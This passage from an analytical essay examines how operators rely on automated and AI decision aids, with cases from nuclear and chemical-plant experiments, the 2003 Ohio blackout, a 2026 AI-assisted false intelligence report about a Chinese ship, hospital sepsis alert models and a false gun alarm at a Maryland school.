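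Low numbers do not explain why situation awareness went up, though. On this point Wickens and colleagues criticise the measure, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. They argue that the questions partly tested general knowledge of the plant and did not test awareness of how its condition was changing. An operator may know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated this complaint in their talk, saying that the measure had responded to changes in the scenarios and worked well in another experiment. That suggests it measures something real, but not necessarily the kind of awareness an operator would need if the software failed.

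The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop, meaning detached from what the automation was doing, however, fitted the lumberjack effect, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. Performance is usually the better evidence, but the experiment did not test it with the aid failing, so the operators may have noticed a weakness that the results could not show.

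In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to all the criticisms and still concluded that evidence for the effect in complex work was lacking. In a 2021 talk at NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens continued to present the effect, alongside experiments on a robotic arm and on an imperfect aid for resolving conflicts between aircraft. The argument had moved on to definitions by 2024, when *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* argued that researchers have never properly settled what counts as an automation failure, and used three aviation safety events to challenge one definition as too narrow.

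The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wickens and colleagues agree that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators in realistic settings, and they consider it an open question whether the effect applies there. The most helpful experiment would test licensed crews with several degrees of automation, measure their normal performance, and use software that sometimes recommends the wrong step. The software in the nuclear study made no such mistakes. The two experiments behind the −0.90 did include wrong diagnoses from the aid, but their participants were students, and the −0.90 does not include how they responded to those diagnoses. The small experiments on icing and military tasks therefore remain better evidence about wrong recommendations than either the −0.90 or the nuclear study.

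### A chemical plant with four kinds of support

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared several kinds of support, including an AI system, in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, so this is not the study of experienced operators that the nuclear dispute calls for. They split into four groups of 23:

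- Group 1 had ordinary alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 2 had alarms that filtered out less critical events, with paper procedures.
- Group 3 had the same filtered alarms, with procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had everything that Group 3 had, plus AI decision support, which detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and recommended steps to recover.

The AI support therefore combined a picture of the situation with recommended actions. The steps it recommended resembled those in the written procedure but were much shorter and adapted to the current state of the plant.

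Every participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup that started slowly while regulating a pump. The hardest was a cooling fault that they could not repair from the control room. During a flood of alarms, they had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes that a colleague in the plant was expected to need to fix the fault.

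In the two easier scenarios, people with AI support reacted and recovered faster than people who had only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, the one clear difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues then fitted two statistical models to data from 87 participants to estimate each group's chance of success. For the hardest scenario, the models gave these results:

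| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| 2: filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| 3: filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| 4: filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI support | 31% | 45% |

Amazu and colleagues concluded from the Bayesian network, a model of how the variables depend on one another, that filtered alarms with paper procedures worked best in the hardest scenario, ahead of the AI support. They suggest paper may have the advantage of being simple and familiar. But in the logistic regression, the AI group ranked first and the paper group third.

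The two models probably give conflicting results partly because they treat the groups differently. The regression seems to enter the type of support as a single number from 1 to 4, with one coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall across the groups. It would therefore have trouble representing a peak at Group 2. The Bayesian network can represent a peak, and it predicted errors slightly better overall (89.5% accuracy against 86%), which is some reason to prefer its ranking. But the groups were small. Success rates of 52% and 31% would correspond to about 12 people out of 23 and six or seven out of 21, a gap that could easily arise by chance, and Amazu and colleagues did not test those two groups directly against each other.

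The study compared each group with the next. In the hardest scenario, filtering the alarms significantly reduced the error rate (p = 0.034), but neither moving to on-screen procedures nor adding AI support made a significant difference. The evidence for filtering alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing paper procedures over AI support. The clear advantage of AI support in the easier scenarios also seems not to have carried over to the hardest one, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

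In this experiment, as in the nuclear study, the plant failed but the AI support did not, so it doesn't test the lumberjack effect. It does suggest that even when the AI is working, the value of its recommendations can depend on how much else the operator has to attend to. In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the strongest predictor of error, and the type of support was among the weakest. Part of the link between alarms and error may run in the other direction, because an operator who is losing control of a reactor will set off more alarms.

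## False pictures of a situation: a 2003 blackout and a 2026 ship report

In the nuclear and chemical-plant experiments, the operators' software kept working when equipment failed, but in northern Ohio on 14 August 2003, the software that should have reported power-line failures stopped before the lines failed. The operators' situation picture was out of date, and nothing on it showed its age. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. In spring 2026, according to CNN, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false situation picture, an intelligence report that was new and stated with confidence.

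Neither output recommended an action. The icing and military experiments suggested that wrong information usually does less harm than a wrong recommendation, and these two cases show what that difference depends on.

### How a control room lost track of its own grid

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004), the fullest account of the blackout, concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. The two most important organisations here are FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO, the Midwest grid operator in Indiana. MISO was the regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's network and many others.

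FirstEnergy's operators could not watch every reading from every line, so they depended on alarm software. The software compared the readings with set limits, and when something changed, it sounded a warning and added an entry to a log. The control room had no large wall map of the network. Without an alarm, an operator had little reason to open the screen for a particular line.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
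|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results because it counts a disconnected line as working |
| 13:07 | An analyst corrects this and gets good results by hand, but forgets to switch the automatic runs back on |
| 13:31 | A generator at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shuts down |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio fails, and MISO's estimator does not receive the change |
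| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephones FirstEnergy about a brief fault on a shared line |
| About 14:40 | MISO staff switch the automatic runs back on, but the estimator fails again |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses its first major line, Chamberlin–Harding, to contact with a tree |
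| 15:32 | It loses a second, Hanna–Juniper |
| 15:41 | It loses a third, Star–South Canton |
| 15:42 | An operator tells FirstEnergy's computer staff that the control-room system is not working properly |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools return to full automatic operation |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the failures begin to spread across the region |

The alarm software did not report its own failure. Measurements still reached the control room, and an operator who opened the right screen could have found the lost lines, though the screens became very slow. But the alarms were silent, as they would have been if nothing were wrong. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted the main one at about 15:08. The restart did not restore the alarms, and the staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

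All this was conventional software. Engineers wrote the alarm rules, and the state estimator solved equations from physics. Neither used machine learning, but a system that does can show outdated information in the same way if its inputs stop arriving and its last output stays on the screen.

### What a state estimator computes

Nobody can measure everything on a large grid, and some of the meters are always slightly wrong. A state estimator takes the measurements that are available and works out the voltages across the network that fit them best. In its standard form, it looks for the state x that minimises

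Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ².

Here zᵢ is a measurement, such as the power flowing along a line, and hᵢ(x) is the value it should have if the network is in state x. σᵢ is the meter's typical error, so the calculation gives more weight to more accurate meters. Once the voltages are known, the software can calculate flows that nobody has measured.

The function h depends on a map of which lines are connected. Suppose two identical lines between the same two towns carry a total of 200 MW (megawatts). If one fails, the meters read 200 and 0. If the software's map still shows both lines as connected, any choice of voltages gives equal flows, and the best fit is 100 MW on each line. Both estimates then differ from the meter readings by 100 MW, far more than meter error could explain.

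MISO's estimator had this kind of trouble with two real lines that day. The large mismatch usefully showed that something was wrong, and the analyst responded to the first one. The estimator then produced a good answer at lunchtime but, without any visible warning, did not run again on its usual five-minute schedule. During the second failure, a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on it that the Stuart–Atlanta line was in service. The engineer kept trying to make the software's results match that status until about 15:29, when a call to the neighbouring coordinator established that the line was out of service.

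This also disabled a second tool, contingency analysis, which uses the estimated state to calculate what would happen if any one line or generator failed next. Operators are supposed to keep the grid able to survive any such loss. After Chamberlin–Harding failed at 15:05, FirstEnergy's network no longer met that standard, and the tool that might have warned MISO was not working.

### Telephone calls that contradicted the screens

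The first call came from American Electric Power (AEP), the utility at the other end of the Star–South Canton line. The line had disconnected and reconnected itself at 14:27, and AEP called five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or log entry for the event, so they discounted the report. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the fault had occurred, but this did not persuade the operators either.

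From about 15:35 the calls came faster. Staff at power stations, including the Perry nuclear plant, reported spikes and unsteady readings, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened in the area. The operators began to accept there was a problem but thought it was probably on somebody else's network, since their own screens showed nothing wrong. At 15:36 MISO telephoned about an overload that might occur if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, but the line had failed four minutes earlier.

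The operators reasonably tried to confirm the surprising calls by checking the alarm log, but the log had stopped at 14:14 and would have contained no entry whether the callers were right or wrong. The calls were better evidence than the log because they came from people with separate instruments. The doctors in the pseudohyperkalaemia case had a similar problem because their second blood test repeated the fault in the first.

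It would still be wrong to say the alarm software caused the blackout. BTW Media points out that the grid was within its operating limits until shortly before 15:05, almost an hour after the alarms stopped. NERC, the industry body that set North American reliability rules, went further in its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and excluded the failed alarm processor from the causes. It blamed decisions by people and organisations, adding that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose." The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed inadequate situational awareness as one of four groups of causes, along with poor understanding of the system, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators.

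Because the alarms were silent, FirstEnergy's operators lost time they needed to respond. They had an hour between losing the first major line and losing Sammis–Star. The task force calculated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed would have stopped the spread. But that would have meant deliberately blacking out a large number of customers, and operators don't do that because of a few odd telephone calls. The operators "took no action", according to the investigation's first findings, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, so theirs was an error of omission.

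### A ship, a manifest and a chatbot

The 2026 case led, or nearly led, to an error of commission. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article of 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

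Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* is one of the fuller retellings of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo). The analyst gave this to a chatbot, which combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar material) and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake.

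The Defense Department has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. It told the Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it remains committed to rigorous verification of intelligence. The public evidence therefore comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

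The uncertainty matters most for the claim that the episode "almost started a war", which is one source's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been dangerous, but China might have responded with anything from a protest to an attack. Because the error was caught before the boarding, the episode gives no evidence of which response would have followed. The claim that forces prepared an operation because of a false report has better support.

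It is also unclear how to divide the blame. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) opens by saying that an analyst misidentified the cargo, whereas Ynet attributes the mistake to the chatbot. Both descriptions could be fair, since the chatbot produced the answer and the analyst passed it on. People do seem to check such answers less than they should. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results and sometimes relied on results they knew were wrong. That research did not study intelligence analysts, who are trained more than most people to question information, so it can only suggest why this analyst passed the answer on.

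### Where each error enters, on Endsley's levels

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) help to distinguish these failures. For a grid operator, they might mean knowing which lines are connected, recognising that the remaining lines are too heavily loaded to be safe, and predicting which one will overload if another fails. Each level depends on the one before it, so an early error usually causes errors at the levels above it.

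FirstEnergy's operators first failed at perception, because they did not know that they had lost three major lines. By the time of the later calls, they knew about spikes at power stations and had reports of disturbances, but they wrongly concluded that the fault was somewhere else, which is a failure of understanding. At MISO, one missing status update affected all three levels. It left the estimator with a wrong fact about one line, so the estimator could not give a usable picture of the present, and without that picture the contingency software could not calculate what might happen next.

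In the ship case, the manifest may have been accurate. Judging by CNN's account, the error entered at the second level, understanding, when the chatbot's answer gave the material the wrong meaning. The officials who read the finished report took "the ship is carrying nuclear components" as a fact rather than someone's interpretation, so one person's error of understanding became an error of perception for everyone else. From that supposed fact, the officials worked out what the cargo implied, where the ship might take it, and how soon they had to act.

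This is partly how intelligence is supposed to work, since a commander cannot inspect the ship's hold in person. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as the sensing and sense-making that decision-makers delegate because they cannot do it firsthand.

### Why a false picture spreads

A situation picture usually has many users, which is a large part of its value. If ten offices each formed their own view of a ship and were each independently wrong 5% of the time, they would almost never all be wrong at once. When all ten rely on one report with the same error rate, they are all wrong 5% of the time. A commander then gets no extra evidence from their agreement, although it may well feel like confirmation.

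More readers also means more people who could catch the mistake. If each of ten readers had a 20% chance of checking the source, the chance that at least one would check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With a 2% chance each, it falls to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and real readers do not decide independently, since each may assume that another has checked. Wide circulation can therefore make a false report more or less likely to go uncorrected, depending on whether anything in it prompts a reader to check the source.

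A summary tends to remove those prompts. Suppose a manifest lists industrial pumps, similar pumps can be used to enrich uranium according to a trade article, and a caller complains about a late delivery in an intercepted conversation. An analyst who reads all three sources can see that only the manifest is about this ship's cargo, and that pumps have many uses. A summary that reads "the vessel is carrying components for uranium enrichment" does not distinguish what a document listed from what somebody inferred. The original report about the ship is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains this error, but an answer assembled from open sources and secret intercepts would be especially prone to it. The second use of AI would have made the problem worse by putting the answer into a format that, according to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to trusting.

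The news coverage of the case went through a milder version of the same process, which readers can check for themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of CNN's sources said that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. Ynet attributes the detail about armed personnel to all four. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* opens by describing a near-decision to "attack" the ship, which is stronger than intercepting or boarding it. A reader who sees all of these articles might think that several newsrooms had confirmed the story, when each was retelling CNN's. People probably wrote these summaries, so provenance (the record of where each claim came from) can be lost without AI. AI makes summaries easier to produce and more fluent, and Hindustan Times reports that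 US agencies have no single standard for checking AI output.

Outdated facts can spread through military systems too. In late February 2026, a US missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children. Military Times reported that, according to sources briefed on preliminary findings, the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a later account in which investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not exchange data. The US military used AI heavily to select targets in that war, but both failures lay in the records and the connections between them, and would also have misled a person working by hand.

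### Whether information is the safest output

The argument for providing information rather than recommendations depends on users examining the evidence before they decide. Officials did eventually examine the ship report, and no boarding took place. An output reading "intercept this vessel" might have led them to act sooner. Neither the blackout nor the ship report can show whether a recommendation would have had that effect, because in neither case did other people receive one based on the same error. Both cases are also famous failures, so they can't show how often situation pictures are right.

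Both cases show that leaving out a recommendation gives little protection when the picture leaves only one reasonable response. A report of nuclear components on a ship in a war zone is close to an order to intercept it. FirstEnergy's screens showed a network without alarms, which implied that the operators should carry on as they were. Adding recommendations would not have helped FirstEnergy, because software working from the same alarm log would have had no basis for recommending a change.

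The user also needs something to check the picture against. The pilots with a status display could check it against the feel of the aircraft, and even they did worse with wrong information than with none. FirstEnergy's operators had reports by telephone but did not trust them. Readers of the ship report had only the report, unless they asked how the analyst had produced it. In the earlier formula, d is the chance that somebody catches an error in time. It can be high for information, but a designer cannot assume that it is just because the output does not name an action.

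Stale pictures are the easier of the two to guard against. If MISO's contingency results had prominently displayed "last run 13:07", anyone consulting them an hour later would have had reason to ask why they hadn't been updated. A time stamp would have helped FirstEnergy less, because on a quiet day the last alarm may well be an hour old. Its operators needed a regular test signal whose absence would reveal a fault. The equivalent for a written report is to attach a source to each claim and mark the claims that software inferred. Attaching sources is harder with intelligence, since many of the people who act on a report aren't cleared to see the intercepts behind it, but the report could still show them which claims were inferred.

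## Alerts: hospital sepsis warnings and a school gun alarm

In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's alarms were silent because their software had stopped. Software that is running normally can also miss a real emergency or raise a false alarm.

Changing an alert's threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other, and with sepsis the increase is large. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, so hospitals want to treat it early, but its first signs, such as fever or a fast pulse, are common in patients who don't have it.

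### Two alerts and 1,000 patients

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and is considering two alert systems. A system's sensitivity is the proportion of the 20 septic patients that it flags. Its specificity is the proportion of the other 980 patients that it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who have sepsis.

| | Alert A | Alert B |
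|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Septic patients flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Septic patients missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 29 |
| Positive predictive value | about 14% | about 29% |

A specificity of 90% sounds respectable, but 10% of 980 people is a lot of people. If π is the proportion of patients who have the condition, the positive predictive value is

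sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The value depends heavily on π, which the software's designer does not control. On a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis instead of 2%, the same Alert A would be correct about 47% of the time. A vendor can therefore report accurate sensitivity and specificity from one hospital while nurses at another find that most of the alerts are wrong.

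Alert A finds four more septic patients than Alert B but raises about 69 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra patient. If staff need ten minutes to deal with a false alarm, that is nearly three hours of work for each extra patient found. Many hospitals would consider this worthwhile, provided that the false alarms did not change how staff responded to the true ones.

### What false alarms and misses do to users

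The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer separated two kinds of trust in an alert. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether compliance (responding when an alert sounds) is independent of reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated alert. When the alert tended to miss events, the students seemed to lose only reliance. When it tended to give false alarms, they lost both, and their overall performance suffered more. So the two kinds of trust were not fully independent. This was a laboratory task with students, and for a single event a miss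 is often worse than a false alarm, because the user has nothing to check.

That difference may also explain part of the result. People who investigate a false alarm learn each time that the software was wrong, but when they and the software both miss an event, they may not find out until much later, or may never connect the event to the missing alert. A nurse could therefore come to distrust the software when it gives a warning but still trust it when it doesn't, even if it deserves less trust in the second case.

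A more sensitive alert can help fewer patients if staff respond to it less often. Alert A flags 16 septic patients and Alert B flags 12, so A leads to more treatment only if staff respond to its alerts more than 75% as often as they would to B's. In a 1995 experiment on alarms of varying reliability, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. If hospital staff did the same, they would act on about 14% of A's 16 correct alerts, or two patients, and about 29% of B's 12, or three or four, so B would help more patients. These numbers exaggerate the problem, because clinicians can look at the patient and don't ignore alerts at random. Even so, choosing a threshold requires considering how staff will respond as well as how accurate the software is.

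### How often clinicians override alerts

The best data on overrides come from drug alerts, which interrupt a doctor who is about to prescribe something. Most of these alerts use fixed rules, such as flagging two drugs that interact, rather than machine learning. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode about 90% of interaction alerts.

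Many overrides are correct, even when the rate is this high. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. The share was 98% for alerts about duplicate drugs, but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a change because of a patient's kidney function. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an alert is useless or people are ignoring a useful one.

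"Alert fatigue" is the decline in response when alerts are frequent. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined its cause among primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. This suggests that the clinicians were overloaded with uninformative messages rather than growing used to alerts. If so, a hospital would do more good by removing bad alerts than by making the remaining ones more noticeable.

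### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, whose electronic health records many US hospitals use, supplied them with a sepsis model trained on data from past patients. The model repeatedly calculated a risk score from the patient's record, and a hospital could set a threshold for triggering an alert. Few outsiders had tested the model when hospitals adopted it, because it was proprietary.

Wong and colleagues (2021) did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model had these results:

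- It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It caught 843 of the septic patients and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%.
- Its specificity was 83%, and 12% of its alerts were right.

Even the 12% overstates what the alerts would have added, because doctors had already recognised sepsis in most of the septic patients the model flagged. Wong and colleagues counted only 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

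Epic objected that the study did not allow for the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. A different threshold would have changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but not how well the scores separated septic patients from others. The usual measure of that separation is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Wong and colleagues found 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. The study covered only one health system, and the AUC could well have been higher elsewhere, but the lack of tuning does not explain the gap.

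Epic has since revised the version that these results describe. Ross (2022) described the main changes in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, published by the health news site STAT. Epic adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients should help with differences between hospitals. It also means that hospitals with the revised version no longer all use the same model, so a good or bad result in one is weaker evidence about the rest.

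The change concerning antibiotic orders addresses a subtler fault. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as a clue can score well by repeating that suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) measured this effect in more than 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. Epic's earlier model had an AUC of 0.62 when the study counted only scores produced before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the study also excluded scores produced after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion, the AUC fell to about the level of chance. Any evaluation of the revised model needs the same restriction. Otherwise, a high AUC may only show that the software agrees with doctors who already suspect an infection.

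A weak predictor can still be a useful alert if the right person receives it. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 patients in one Ohio emergency department. The Epic model's warnings went to doctors and pharmacists for about half of the patients and stayed hidden for the rest. The first group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the second, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. This was one small trial, and emergency patients differ from patients already on a ward. But many emergency patients wait to see a doctor, so an alert can save time even if it only flags what the doctor would soon suspect.

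### Sepsis alerts and survival

The best-known sepsis alert with good results is TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University. It prompts the clinician to open a page in the patient's record, review the reasons for the alert, and confirm or dismiss it. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) reports on the use of TREWS with 590,736 patients in five hospitals.

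The main analysis covered 6,877 septic patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of about 19%.

The study was not randomised, and every patient in this comparison had an alert. It therefore shows that patients did better when someone responded promptly, but not whether having TREWS in the hospital improved their outcomes. A clinician might confirm an alert quickly because the patient has typical signs of sepsis, or slowly because the ward is short of staff, and either circumstance could affect survival regardless of the software. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity, but no health record captures every such factor. The analysis also leaves out the septic patients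 whom TREWS missed.

Henry and colleagues (2022) reported in a companion paper that clinicians evaluated 89% of the system's alerts and confirmed 38% of those. That is a far better response than drug-interaction alerts get. The page of evidence that accompanied each alert may have helped, but the alerts were also right more often than Epic's had been at Michigan, and that alone should have improved compliance.

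A much simpler alert provides stronger evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) tested an alert that used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Researchers switched it on in random order across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, using the wards still waiting for it as a comparison. Among roughly 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The trial involved no machine learning, so it doesn't show whether a learned model would do better, but it is a reason not to conclude from the Michigan study that sepsis alerts in general are useless.

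### A gun detector for 9,500 cameras

A false sepsis alert usually wastes a few minutes and may lead to an unnecessary blood test or course of antibiotics. On 20 October 2025, a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, led armed police to handcuff teenagers who were waiting for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of crisps. School safety staff had cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

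The alert came from software by Omnilert, a company in Virginia. The software searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). Omnilert's staff review possible weapons above a set threshold and pass on those they accept. In Baltimore County, trained staff in the school system's safety department then look at the image. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), these staff call the police if they validate the alert, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it.

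Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it designed the system to send reviewers anything that might be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). This threshold is sensible for the first step, since a trained person can check a picture in seconds. Sending armed officers towards a teenager can lead to a death, so the second step needs much stronger evidence. But the arrangement is only safe if an alert cannot reach the police without passing the reviewers.

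The reviewers have many alerts to reject. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, a report on the incident by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that school staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which had required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, treats this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. However, an alert can be correct without requiring a call, for example if it detects a police officer's holstered pistol. The proportion of alerts that matter still seems to be far lower than for the sepsis models.

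That doesn't necessarily mean the detector is crude. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so if the lawyer is right, each camera produces a false alarm about once every two years. The county would still get more than 4,000 a year, because it has so many cameras and so few guns in its schools. The software gave the Kenwood image a 90% confidence rating, according to the complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Unless most of the county's alerts had much lower ratings, that figure cannot mean that nine out of ten such alerts involve a weapon, though a principal reading it on a phone might easily think so.

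The same company's software has also missed a gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria and then himself. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* describes a survivor's lawsuit alleging that Omnilert knew or should have known about limitations that could cause such failures. Soon after the shooting, before the lawsuit, Omnilert's chief executive told NBC News that the gun was not visible to the cameras, so the software had not failed to recognise it. That may be true, but it makes little difference to someone who takes the absence of an alert to mean there is no gun. If software recognised 95% of visible guns and only half of all guns came into view, its sensitivity to guns in the school would be about 48%.

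### How a cancelled alert brought the police

The school system published most of the times below, and the complaint gives the time of dispatch.

| Time (evening) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who contacts the local precinct |
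| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers, according to the complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The first human check, by Omnilert's staff, failed. In the CBS News report *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, a company spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that staff verified and forwarded it within seconds. The second check quickly succeeded when three people cancelled the alert. All three had the authority to do so, and one worked for the police.

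But the alert had also gone to people with no role in judging it. According to the inspector general, fifteen people received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal was among those notified only for awareness. She opened the text message, followed its link to the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could hide the text announcing the cancellation, the inspector general noted. The principal told investigators that she noticed this text only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds.

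The lawsuit, which four students filed on 17 November 2026, alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News. That implies she knew of the reviewers' decision and rejected it, whereas in the inspector general's account she did not know of it. The difference matters for deciding who was at fault. Her letter to parents, which WMAR-2 News published, mentions the cancellation and then her call to the officer, but does not make clear when she learned of the cancellation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

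On either account, the alert began as an image for trained staff to assess and had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon by the time officers set out. As with the intelligence report about the Chinese ship, the people at the end of the chain received a conclusion without the doubts attached to it. The complaint alleges that the officers also had the picture and did not look at it before they drew their guns. If so, they had the evidence to question the report, but very little reason to stop and study a photograph while they believed someone in front of them was armed.

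Wide circulation helped the error survive. In the ship case, more readers meant more chances for someone to catch the mistake. At Kenwood somebody had already caught it, and each extra recipient was another person who might act on the original alert without seeing the correction. Suppose that each recipient independently has a 98% chance of noticing a cancellation. With three recipients, the chance that at least one overlooks it is about 6%. With 15, it is about 26%. (The 98% is invented, and most people who overlooked a cancellation would not call the police.)

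When an alert goes to several people at once, it is better to split the earlier formula's d (the chance of catching an error) into the chance that someone recognises the error and the chance that the correction reaches everyone who might act. The school system did well at recognising the error, and it had 11 minutes to get the correction to the principal before she made her call. More accurate software would have prevented this alarm, but faster reviewers would have made no difference.

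Omnilert and the superintendent both said at the time that the system had worked as designed. This is true of the software and the reviewers, but harder to accept of the whole arrangement. People who were not supposed to act on alerts received them before the school system's safety staff had reviewed them, and in a format that could hide the fact they most needed.

### Bias, and what to repair

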